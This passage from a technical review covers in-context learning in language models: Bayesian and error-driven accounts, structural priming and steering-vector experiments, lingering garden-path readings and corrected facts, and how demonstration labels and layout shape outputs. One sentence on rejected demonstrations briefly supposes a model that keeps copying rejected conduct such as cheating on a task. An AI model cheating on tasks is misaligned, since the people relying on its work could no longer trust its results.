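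Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two processes in a real model, LLaMA-7B. They either put up to eight demonstrations in its context or fine-tuned it on them. The two methods made different tokens probable. Reordering the demonstrations also changed the output more when they were in the context than when the model was fine-tuned on them. They concluded that a network can be built to imitate gradient descent, but that nobody has shown that ordinary language models do so.

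### In-context learning as inference about the task

The main rival view is that demonstrations tell the model what kind of text it is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, illustrate this with a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The next word could be "a", as in "a physicist", but GPT-3's top choice is "Polish". On their account, the model has learned from documents such as biographies to infer a hidden concept, which here is the pattern of a name followed by a nationality. Its prediction is an average over the possible concepts:

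P(output given prompt) = the sum over concepts of P(output given concept and prompt) × P(concept given prompt)

Each example makes some concepts more probable and others less so. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the training text, the right concept becomes the most probable as examples accumulate, even though a list of unrelated people doesn't look like any real biography.

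Bigelow and colleagues fitted their Bayesian formula, in which later examples count for less, to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to yes/no questions. The prompts contained up to 128 answers from a persona, such as a psychopathic or nihilistic one. The formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. A strict Bayesian, however, would give equal weight to independent examples that are equally informative.

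A stricter test uses the martingale property. If a Bayesian gives a label a probability of 60%, the probability it expects to give after seeing one more example should also average 60%. If it expected a higher average, it should already have raised its estimate. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models for this property. They found violations, according to the summary in *AutoElicit* (2024), and argued that in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. Neither theory describes real models exactly, though either could still be a useful approximation.

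### Testing models with verb preferences

In their first study, Zhou and colleagues used the inverse frequency effect to test for error-driven learning. Error-driven learning predicts that a double-object prime has a larger effect with "passed" than with "gave", while the standard version of residual activation predicts no difference.

The researchers measured how expected a structure was from each model's own probabilities. For every sentence, they divided the probability of the prepositional version by the combined probability of both versions, then averaged the results for each verb to get its prepositional share. They then computed the same share for target sentences that followed a prime with that verb. The material came from Prime-LM and included 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of prime and target sentences. The two sentences in each pair shared no content words.

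If surprise matters, the share of prepositional datives among the targets should fall as the prime verb's own share of prepositional datives rises, whichever structure the prime uses. A verb that prefers prepositional datives makes a double-object prime more surprising, which should push the model further towards double objects. The same verb makes a prepositional prime less surprising, which should weaken the push towards prepositional datives.

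Zhou and colleagues first checked the method with real weight updates. They fine-tuned only the smallest GPT-2, on one prime at a time, then measured its preferences on the targets. Both slopes were negative, but only the one after double-object primes was statistically reliable. The test can therefore miss error-driven learning even when it is certainly present.

They then put the prime in the context without changing the weights. The table shows the results for sentences with a pronoun as the recipient ("gave her a book"). The priming column is the difference between the effects of the two primes, in percentage points, for a verb that never takes a prepositional dative. The slopes show how much the targets' prepositional share changes, also in points, between such a verb and one that always takes a prepositional dative. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

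| Model | Priming | Slope after prepositional primes | Slope after double-object primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 9.5 | −1.3 | −2.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 8.9 | 1.1 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 16.3 | −2.0 | −8.6* |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 15.0 | −1.2 | −9.5* |
| Llama-2 13B | 17.8 | −5.9* | −9.9* |
| GPT-3 | 18.0 | −7.8* | −7.8* |

All the models showed ordinary priming, but none of the GPT-2 models showed a reliable effect of surprise. The Llama-2 models showed one mainly after double-object primes, and GPT-3 showed one after both kinds of prime. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* also reports an inverse frequency effect that depends on the verb.

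Zhou and colleagues conclude that the effect grows with model size and that in-context learning, at least in this case, is error-driven. The evidence on size is weak. The clearest difference is between GPT-2 and the later models, but those models were also trained on different data from GPT-2. GPT-3 is more than ten times as large as Llama-2 13B, yet its average slope is no steeper.

When the recipients were nouns, every confidence interval included zero. The researchers suggest that models adapt better to pronoun sentences because those are more common in training text. But after double-object primes, the larger models' slopes were steeper with nouns than with pronouns (−17.7 for Llama-2 13B and −14.5 for GPT-3). The intervals for nouns were also much wider, so the noun and pronoun results may differ more in precision than in size.

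The slopes also suggest that surprise explains only part of priming. In the simplified update rule for human priming, each prime's effect is a fixed fraction of its prediction error. For a verb with prepositional share b, the error is 1 − b after a prepositional prime and b after a double-object prime. These errors add up to 1, so under this rule the difference between the two primes' effects would equal the fixed fraction, and both slopes would be minus that fraction. If GPT-3 followed the rule, its slopes would be −18.0, but they are −7.8. More than half of its priming therefore seems not to depend on how well the prime suited its verb, although errors in measuring the verbs' preferences could also flatten the slopes.

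### Extracting a steering vector from primes

These results show how models behave but not how they compute the effect. In a 2026 follow-up, Zhou and colleagues looked for its source in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. They used steering vectors, which researchers add to these activations to change the output. If a vector taken from primes has the same effect as the primes, it must carry the information that produces the effect.

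The dataset contained 22 verbs and 23,100 sentences. The researchers extracted and used each vector as follows:

1. They chose a verb and a structure, such as "gave" with a double object, and joined several sentences that shared both but had no other content words in common.
2. They ran the model and recorded its activations at the verb of the last sentence. The model had not yet seen the words that reveal that sentence's structure, so the earlier sentences were its only guide to it.
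3. They averaged the activations from ten such sequences to make one vector.
4. They added the vector to the activations at the verb of a new sentence, which had a different verb and no prime before it.

Most reported results come from Llama-2 13B, which has 40 layers. Vectors from layer 10 did not reliably cause priming. For most verbs, vectors from prepositional and double-object primes could push the model in the same direction. From layer 15 on, prepositional vectors raised the prepositional share for every verb, and double-object vectors lowered it. Two Llama 3 models gave similar results.

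The delay probably reflects the order in which the model processes information. A simple classifier could already identify from layer 5 which structure the primes had used, but the model may need further layers to turn that information into a prediction about the next sentence.

### Changing the verb preference inside the vector

To find out how a vector represents a verb's preference, the researchers reduced 2,200 vectors to the 50 directions along which they varied most. They then fitted a regression to predict the verb's prepositional share from a vector's position along those directions. They used the regression to calculate the smallest change that would give a vector any chosen share. Then they converted the edited vector back to the original number of dimensions and added it to the model as before.

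They compared four versions:

- **Unchanged:** the vector kept its original verb preference. The more the prime's verb favoured prepositional datives, the more the model used them.
- **Flipped:** a prepositional share of 0.8 became 0.2, and so on. The relationship reversed.
- **Fully prepositional:** every vector received a share of 1. The differences between verbs almost disappeared.
- **Fully double-object:** every vector received a share of 0. The differences almost disappeared here too.

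The edits left the effect of the prime's structure in place and worked from as early as layer 5. They are good evidence that the model uses the verb preference in the vector when it chooses a structure.

However, the unchanged vectors had positive slopes, the opposite of the inverse frequency effect. The vector from a double-object prime with "passed" pushed the model towards double objects less than the one from "gave" did, although the more surprising prime should have the stronger effect. This was apparently because the "passed" vector also carried that verb's preference for prepositional datives.

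The extraction method may have caused this. The researchers recorded activations at the same verb that appeared in the primes, so a vector from "passed" primes contains the model's representation of "passed". Adding this vector to a sentence with "sent" may make the model treat "sent" partly like "passed". Subtracting the activations for the same verb without any primes would remove much of this influence. Bigelow and colleagues similarly build a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set.

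### An error signal with no natural effect

The vectors might still encode how surprising each prime was. Zhou and colleagues defined the error of a double-object prime as its verb's prepositional share, and subtracted 1 from that share for a prepositional prime. If "passed" has a share of 0.8, a double-object prime has an error of 0.8 and a prepositional prime has an error of −0.2. A positive error means the model should adjust towards double objects, and a negative error means it should adjust towards prepositional sentences.

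They could predict this error from the vectors, even for verbs left out of the regression. The correlation reached 0.91 in the middle layers. Structure alone determines the sign of the error, so some of that accuracy comes from recognising the structure. The researchers then edited the error as they had edited the verb preference. From layer 15 on, these edits changed the model's choices as error-driven learning predicts.

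But adding the unedited vectors still didn't make surprising primes more effective, so there was no inverse frequency effect. The vectors do contain an error signal, which can influence the output when researchers change it.

This result applies only to the vectors. The same model, Llama-2 13B, did show the inverse frequency effect when the primes were in its context. The vectors came from the verb position alone, and the signal might be stronger later in the sentence, once the structure is clear. Zhou and colleagues suggest that steering vectors capture something like residual activation, while the error-driven part of priming may need a change to the computation itself, such as the implicit weight update that Dherin and colleagues describe. That would match accounts of human priming that combine two mechanisms, but nobody has tested it yet.

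### Whether the effect requires error-driven learning

Reitter and colleagues' memory model produces an inverse frequency effect for a structure's overall frequency without any prediction error. So for overall frequency, Zhou and colleagues go too far when they assume, following psychology, that only error-driven learning can produce the effect. But in the memory model, each structure has its own base level of activation, as *What is the next structure?* explains. A double object starts from the same level with "gave" and with "passed", so base levels alone can't explain an effect of the verb. Comparing verbs is therefore a better test of error-driven learning than comparing structures.

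It also reduces the problem that some structures have less room to increase than others. That problem could explain why passive primes increased passives in *Stronger Syntactic Alignment in the Presence of an Interlocutor* but active primes did not increase actives. The targets in Zhou and colleagues' first study came from a shared pool, so they had roughly the same room to change whichever verb was in the prime.

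The pool of targets differed slightly between verbs, though, because the targets never used the prime's own verb. This can produce a negative slope without any learning, because leaving out a verb with a high prepositional share lowers the average share of the remaining verbs. If the targets were spread evenly over the other 21 verbs, leaving out a verb that always takes prepositional datives would make the average 1/21, or 4.8 percentage points, lower than leaving out one that never does. Of the slopes with an asterisk in the table, only Llama-2 13B's after double-object primes has a confidence interval that excludes −4.8.

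The actual bias could be smaller. GPT-2's nearly flat slopes suggest that either its bias was smaller or an opposite tendency cancelled it out. Measuring how much each target changes from its own unprimed preference would answer the question. Until then, the evidence that surprise affects models is weaker than the asterisks suggest.

Even a clear effect would not rule out Bayesian inference. *Rational Adaptation in Lexical Prediction* notes that larger prediction errors lead to larger updates in both Bayesian and reinforcement-learning models. According to *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), Levy showed in 2008 that a word's surprisal equals how much it changes a Bayesian reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure.

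Suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to reading ordinary text and a 10% probability to reading text in which the odds of a double object are six times as high.

| Prime | Probability in ordinary text | Probability in double-object text | Strength of evidence | Belief in double-object text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double object with "gave" | 80% | 96% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Double object with "passed" | 20% | 60% | 3 | 25% |

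The strength of the evidence is the second probability divided by the first. The surprising prime changes the belief much more, even though the model has only identified the kind of text, without correcting an error.

In simple cases, the arithmetic of the two theories is the same. Suppose a learner estimates a structure's probability, p, as the share of n sentences in which it has occurred, which is a basic form of Bayesian learning. One more occurrence raises the estimate by (1 − p)/(n + 1), which is the error-driven rule with a rate of 1/(n + 1). Another occurrence raises the estimate from 20% to 27% if the structure has occurred in 2 of 10 sentences, but only from 80% to 82% if it has occurred in 8 of 10.

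The main difference is that the counting learner's rate falls as evidence accumulates, so the order of the examples doesn't affect its final estimate. The strong order effects that Shen and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B count against simple counting. But a Bayesian who expects a text to change as it goes along would give recent examples more weight, so order effects don't rule out Bayesian inference in general.

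## Does a rejected reading still influence later text?

A reading that a sentence has ruled out can still influence later text, in people and in language models. The evidence comes from garden-path sentences, which readers at first misread. In the earlier example, "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take "the deer" as the object of "hunted". But "ran" needs a subject, and only "the deer" is available, so readers have to start a new clause there and leave "hunted" without an object. A comma after "hunted" prevents the mistake.

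### What people keep

In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) had students read such sentences and answer questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" When the students read at their own pace, 36.1% wrongly answered yes. Only 13.5% did so after control sentences that named a different hunted animal, such as "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods". Students were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Wrong answers fell to 21.2% when the rest of the sentence made the hunt implausible, for example by having the deer pace in a zoo.

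These students may never have worked out the correct structure, or they may have worked it out without discarding the wrong one. In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) tracked people's eyes as they read a sentence that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried" and went on to say that she "gave himself" a few days to reply. "Himself" clashes with "mother" only if the reader has taken "David's mother" as the subject of "gave". Readers slowed down at the clash whether or not a comma had prevented the garden path. Slattery and colleagues concluded that people build the correct structure but fail to erase the first one completely.

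The structure a reader abandons also primes later text. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (2006), Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues had people read a garden-path sentence about a man visiting some children, or the same sentence with a comma, and then complete a fragment such as "When the doctor was visiting". In the first of three experiments, participants gave the verb an object in 33.6% of completions after the garden-path sentence, compared with 29.1% after the comma version. The effect didn't depend on repeating the verb.

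This is an odds ratio of about 1.2, well below the 1.67 typical of ordinary priming without shared words. The comma version also primes verbs without objects, so we can't tell from the two percentages whether the garden path encouraged objects or just discouraged them less than the comma version did.

The evidence from reading is narrower. Fujita and Cunnings (2020) tested 48 native and 48 non-native English speakers in *Lingering misinterpretation in native and non-native sentence processing*. Garden-path sentences took longer to read after another garden-path sentence than after a version disambiguated by a comma, but only when both sentences had the same verb.

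### Matching the primes

Ding ran a similar priming experiment on 24 models with publicly available weights, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The main set had 93 garden-path sentences. Each served as a prime for many target fragments that shared no content words with it, such as "While the nurse washed". For each target, Ding compared two continuations with the same words in the same order:

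L = log P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

A higher L means the model favours "the baby" as the object of "washed". Comparing L after the garden path with L after the comma version, as in the human study, would be misleading for a model, because a prime without a comma may simply make commas less likely in the text that follows. Each garden path therefore had three matched versions.

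| Prime | Comma | Verb can take an object | Object reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." | No | Yes | Built, then abandoned |
| "While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods." | Yes | Yes | Ruled out by the comma |
| "While the man slept the deer ran into the woods." | No | No | Ruled out by the verb |
| "While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods." | Yes | No | Ruled out by both |

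The influence of the abandoned reading, which Ding calls the residue, is then:

residue = (L after "hunted the deer" − L after "slept the deer") − (L after "hunted, the deer" − L after "slept, the deer")

Suppose a missing comma adds c to L, a verb like "hunted" adds v, and the abandoned reading adds a. The first bracket is (a + c + v) − c, or a + v. The second is v, so subtracting it from the first leaves a.

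In the 22 models that took part in every priming test, the residue averaged 0.72 nats (natural-log units), enough to double the odds of an object. It was positive in all 22 and statistically reliable in 21. Ding compared this with the effect of "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer really is the object. The residue was 76% as large as that effect, so abandoning the reading removed only about a quarter of its influence. On 48 sentences held back until Ding had finalized the analysis, the residue was again positive in every model, but the median was only 0.36 nats.

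The subtraction works only if the effects of the comma and the verb add up. A model might instead infer that this writer leaves out commas after verbs that can take objects, and the subtraction wouldn't remove the effect of that inference. Ding tested this with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which also lacks the comma, but where "they" can't be an object. With this sentence as the comparison, the effect was 0.47 nats, about two thirds of the original. Most of the residue therefore requires a noun that could have been an object. Ding attributes the remaining third to the object that models predict after "hunted", although a comma habit could also explain it.

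The words "hunted the deer" might also influence later text regardless of the grammar. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same words, but the deer can't be the object. This sentence typically produced only 12% as much residue as the garden-path sentence. But the figure was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over 50% in two Qwen models, so part of the effect in some strong models comes from the word sequence itself.

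### What the models wrote

The rejected reading also influences generated text. Twelve models each completed the target fragments after every kind of prime. In the matched contrast, the rejected reading raised the share of completions with an object by an average of 5.0 percentage points. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 models, and in all 12 when Ding refined the rules for classifying completions.

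The simpler comparison from the human study gave a very different result. Seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models wrote reliably fewer objects after a garden-path sentence than after the version with a comma. In Llama-3.1-70B the drop was 17.6 points.

The reason is that the models had started writing garden-path sentences. These made up to 29% of a model's completions after a garden-path prime, and at most 2.4% after a comma prime. Each one copied both the prime's final structure and its missing comma, so it counted as a completion without an object. People in the original study said their completions aloud, so they had no commas to leave out.

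When Ding excluded the garden-path completions, all 12 models produced objects more often after a garden path, by a median of 10 points. But the excluded completions have no object, so removing them automatically raises the share of completions that do. The matched contrast is therefore better evidence.

### An opposite effect that grows with surprise

When the models wrote garden paths of their own, they were adapting to the structure that turned out to be right. This adaptation counteracts the residue of the rejected reading, most clearly when a model reads a second garden path, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried". The residue alone should make "cried" more surprising after a garden-path prime, because it strengthens the model's expectation that the baby is the object. Yet the average increase was only 0.05 nats, and four models showed a reliable decrease.

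Ding separated the two effects by relating each to a different property of the prime. The residue should depend on how strongly the model expected an object after "hunted", and the adaptation on how much the missing comma increased the surprisal of "ran", where the prediction fails. Stronger object expectation did increase the prime's effect on "cried" in all 22 models, and a larger increase in surprisal at "ran" reduced that effect in 21.

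Sentences with a more surprising correction may also differ in other ways. In a further test, Ding kept each prime the same up to "the deer" and varied only how it continued, which is the comparison needed to test the correction prediction. More surprising continuations produced more adaptation in the three models that had shown the pattern before, and made no difference in two that had not.

The adaptation is less dependable than the residue. On the held-back sentences, its link with surprise appeared in only 9 of 15 models. The link was also absent for another kind of garden path, "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", although that kind did leave a small residue in 19 of 22 models. On L, the measure closest to writing, greater surprise at "ran" went with a larger residue in most models rather than a smaller one.

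### Locating the two effects

Activation patching can show where in the prime each effect comes from. The method replaces some of a model's internal states with states from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal states.
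2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the states at one chosen place with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it does, the states at that place carry information about the landmark.

Garden-path sentences suit this method because a language model never revises its earlier states. When it reaches "ran", it has already processed "the deer" as an object. The states for "ran into the woods" can reflect the correct structure, and the model can use both these and the earlier states when it processes later text.

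Ding replaced the states for "the deer" with states from the comma version, where the deer is a subject from the start. In a separate test, Ding replaced only the states for "ran into the woods". The table gives results for five of the nine models. The last two columns show how each replacement changed the prime's effect on the surprisal of "cried".

| Model | Residue left after replacing "the deer" | Residue left after replacing "ran into the woods" | Change for "cried", replacing "the deer" | Change for "cried", replacing "ran into the woods" |
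|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% | −0.26 nats | +0.22 nats |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 103% | −0.83 nats | +1.33 nats |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% | −1.11 nats | +2.00 nats |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% | −0.72 nats | +1.55 nats |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% | −0.79 nats | +1.46 nats |

The residue comes mainly from the states for "the deer", which the models compute before the correction. Replacing those states removed almost all of the residue in the two largest models, though about a fifth could remain within the margins of error. The adaptation comes from the states computed after the correction. Without them, "cried" became more surprising in all nine models, and the residue nearly doubled in the two largest because the adaptation no longer offset it.

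The replacement states came from a sentence with a comma, so they might have carried information about punctuation as well as structure. But states from "While the man slept the deer ran", which has no comma, also removed more than half of the residue in all seven models tested. The disruption caused by swapping states doesn't explain the loss either, because 70% to 111% of the residue remained when Ding swapped in states from a different context where "the deer" was an object.

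The results fit an account of priming with two mechanisms, in which residual activation describes the residue and error-driven learning describes the adaptation. They may also explain why Zhou and colleagues' steering vectors produced no inverse frequency effect, since the vectors came from the verb and the adaptation comes from later positions. But Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

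### Corrected facts

Ding also tested statements that the context explicitly corrects, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then completed the sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control version, the first sentence was "The dinner is on Thursday", so the model still saw the word "Thursday".

In eight of nine models, the corrected statement shifted the answer towards the old value. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shifted away from it. In the eight models, the statement multiplied the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by about 1.8 to 10 compared with the control, though a model can shift this way and still usually answer "Monday".

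Later text draws on the abandoned reading by attending directly to "the deer", but the old value usually reached the answer through the text in between, including the correction itself. In six models, the old value still influenced the answer when Ding blocked only the answer from attending to the original statement, but not when Ding blocked all later text from doing so. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the answer drew on the original statement directly.

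Other experiments have found the same persistence when a value changes many times. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), when models answered wrongly, they tended to give values that had since been replaced. *Learning to Forget* (2026) summarises this work as showing that accuracy falls steadily towards zero as old values accumulate, even when the current value comes right before the question. Telling the model to ignore the old values helps only a little. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), old values disrupted memory for new ones more than the reverse in all 39 models tested.

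Models can also overreact to a correction. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes cases in which the context withdraws one reason for a correct answer but other evidence still supports the answer. Models often gave up the answer along with the reason.

### Demonstrations that a user rejects

Suppose a user rejects an answer written as a list and the model rewrites it as a paragraph. By analogy with garden-path sentences, both versions should influence the next answer. The model might write paragraphs most of the time but still write more lists than it would have without the rejected answer in its context. Ding concludes that adding a correction is less effective than removing the corrected text, so deleting or editing a bad demonstration should work better than leaving it in and objecting to it.

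There is less reason to expect a more emphatic complaint to help. How surprising the correction was mainly affected how models processed a later garden-path sentence, and greater surprise didn't weaken the rejected reading's lingering influence on the measure closest to writing.

Asking the model whether it has accepted the correction is also a poor check. Like people, models often wrongly answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?" after a garden-path sentence, but the sentences that produced the most wrong answers were not the ones whose rejected readings most influenced later text.

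The analogy is limited because the model builds and drops a garden path's first reading within a few words, while a rejected list is long and stays in the context. A complaint also indicates what the user wants. Chat models learn to act on such complaints, but most of the models in these experiments were base models, and Ding tested all the models without the markers that separate a user's turns from the model's. The only model that moved away from corrected facts was a chat model, though another chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did not.

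The experiments also concern sentence structures and simple facts, so they don't show whether a model keeps copying rejected conduct, such as cheating on a task. That conduct could persist or disappear independently of the form in which the model first saw it.

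## What the form of demonstrations does in harmless tasks

Demonstrations can help a language model even when their answers are wrong, because they also show which answers are possible and how to format them. Researchers have found this with ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In these tasks a wrong answer can have the same format as a right one, so researchers can change whether the answers are correct without changing their format.

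### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The largest model was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Prompts usually contained 16 demonstrations, each pairing a text with a label, such as a review with "positive". The researchers varied features of the demonstrations.

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
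|---|---|
| Random labels from the task's own set | 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels |
| Texts of an unrelated kind | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four comparisons |
| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the task's set |
| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | About the same as no demonstrations, or worse |

Replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones lowered performance by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The match between a text and its label, which is part of a demonstration's content, mattered less than two parts of the form: the set of labels and the pairing of every text with a label. The set of labels mattered only when the model had to produce a label. When the model instead computed how probable the text was given each label, using random English words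 as labels lowered performance by at most 2 points.

In a task with two labels, half of random labels are right by chance, but demonstrations with only wrong labels still kept at least 92% of the benefit in three of four comparisons. The exception was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which lost nearly 10 points in classification.

The models probably already knew how to judge a review and needed the demonstrations mainly to identify the task. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* that demonstrations did little to help models tell the categories apart. In Min and colleagues' experiments, scores rose little beyond eight demonstrations, so a few examples may be enough to convey the form.

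### When correct labels matter

Later experiments found that correct labels matter more than Min and colleagues' results had suggested. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined those results and found that models were sensitive to labels in some settings. Flipped labels are a stricter test than random ones, because a model that follows them has to call a good review "negative". According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models ignored flipped labels, while large ones could follow them. Large models were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

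Smaller recent models still don't learn flipped labels from demonstrations. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), flipping the labels generally made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less accurate, but the model never switched to using the labels with their reversed meanings, even with eight demonstrations.

Demonstrations with reassigned labels misled a larger model more than a smaller one. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories. They kept the demonstration texts but reassigned their labels, for example swapping "assassination" and "terrorism". On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.43, although the prompt still contained the correct definitions. Across three datasets and two models, F1 fell by 0.03 to 0.38.

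These demonstrations were unusually influential because the researchers selected the ones most similar to each new text. In two of the datasets, choosing the most common label among the demonstrations, without a language model, gave 74% to 93% of the improvement that they gave Mistral-7B. A model can therefore gain a lot by copying the label of a similar example.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) also found a larger effect of random labels than Min and colleagues had. Three models with up to 8 billion parameters matched descriptions to one of four animals. They scored 78% to 92% with balanced labels and 45% to 73% with random ones. Only about a quarter of random labels are right when there are four to choose from, which may explain part of the difference. When all eight demonstrations had the same label, one that was wrong for the new question, the models scored 0%.

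The order of the demonstrations also mattered. In a version of the task with two animals, one demonstration with the right label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first.

### Copying an answer's form without its content

Liu then used nonsense words as labels: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The models gave these five words 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%, even when the description fitted a dog. They treated whatever words appeared in the label position as the possible answers.

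Another of Liu's experiments separated form from content. The demonstrations were reviews labelled "very positive" or "very negative". Without demonstrations, the models almost never began an answer with "very". With them, the probability of starting with "very" was 74% to 98%, whether the labels were all positive, all negative or balanced. The word after "very" did depend on the labels. The probability of "positive" was 80% to 86% when every label was "very positive", and 5% to 17% when every label was "very negative".

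Liu concludes that the models copied a template rather than individual words, because demonstrations labelled just "positive" did not make them write "very". But those labels did not contain "very", so the models had no "very" to copy. The experiment shows that a model can copy an opening without the opening determining what it writes next, but simple word copying could explain both parts of the experiment.

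*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a similar result for two models that take audio recordings as input. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations did not change how often the models followed the demonstrated output format.

Most of Liu's results come from base models, and chat models may copy labels less rigidly. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gap between balanced and uniform labels shrank to 18 points when the prompt used the model's usual chat format. Another chat model showed the reverse pattern, so the evidence is weak.

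### Sensitivity to layout

Small layout changes can affect accuracy as much as changes to the labels. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which changing spacing, separators and capital letters altered some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between demonstrations could shift accuracy by 30 points.

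Such figures can exaggerate how much the layout affects a model's ability to do the task. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 responses from four instruction-tuned models. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether software could extract an answer from the response, so a correct answer in an unexpected layout may get no credit.

Newer results suggest that layout matters less in stronger models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models were less sensitive to a prompt's wording and layout, and that chat models were less sensitive than their base versions. Adding one demonstration also made models much less sensitive, perhaps because it shows the model how to read the prompt.

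Strong models also need demonstrations less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples improved the performance of models such as Qwen2.5-72B on maths problems little or not at all. Min and colleagues' finding that labels barely matter has therefore held up less well than their finding that demonstrations convey a form. However, none of the label experiments used the strongest current systems, so it is uncertain how far either finding applies to them.

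### How repeated words strengthen each other

Models may copy labels and opening phrases because each repetition strengthens the connection between words that occur together. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* by repeating the sentence "Answer is A". LLaMA-7B's probability of writing "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repetition had a similar effect on strings of random tokens, which have no grammar or meaning.

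The researchers then kept only two tokens the same in each repetition and replaced the others at random. The probability of the second token still rose after several repetitions, from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them. The size of the gap made little difference. The effects were stronger in larger models.

In demonstrations, the repeated tokens are often part of the layout. Yan and colleagues gave models worked maths problems in which every solution began "Let's think step by step". The models learned to begin the same way, but nearly all of this effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the line break before the phrase with random tokens. Whether a model copies an opening phrase can therefore depend heavily on the marker just before it.

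Even correct demonstrations can mislead a model in this way. In one test, Yan and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer in every demonstration was D. Compared with ordinary demonstrations, five of these raised accuracy from 60% to 77% on new questions whose answer was D, but lowered it from 64% to 58% on the others.

These results fit the accumulation prediction, but they also show that accumulation is limited evidence of structural priming. If repetition strengthens even random tokens, an effect that grows with repetition doesn't show that a model has represented a structure.

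### Parallel phrases in training text

This habit helps models predict real text, because real text repeats itself. Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, the more likely it was to appear again. Text also repeats looser patterns, in pairs of phrases that resemble demonstrations of a task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, give the example of "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later in the same passage, "Infant mortality in 2013".

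Chen and colleagues tested whether in-context learning depends on these pairs:

1. They trained GPT-2 briefly on earlier phrases in a passage and checked whether it became better at predicting the last token of a later phrase. A large improvement marked the phrases as parallel.
2. They replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random token, which broke the parallel.
3. They continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on the altered text and tested them on nine tasks with 64 to 128 demonstrations.

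Accuracy, measured as the improvement over guessing, fell by 51% compared with models trained on unaltered text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by only 2%. After fine-tuning on examples, both groups performed about equally well, so the models had not simply become worse at the tasks. Exact repetition explained only part of the drop, since accuracy still fell by 38% when the researchers left alone the pairs that ended in the same two tokens.

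However, the models had already learned from ordinary text before the experiment. They may have learned from the altered text that patterns no longer continue, which is different from never having seen parallel phrases. The study therefore shows that the altered text can weaken in-context learning, but not that parallel phrases created the ability.

The parallel phrases shared grammatical patterns, formats or facts, and the two phrases in a pair were on average 343 tokens apart. Some of this repetition may come from structural priming in the people who wrote the text. If so, models could learn to repeat structures by predicting such text, without sharing the mechanism that causes priming in people.

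### Induction heads

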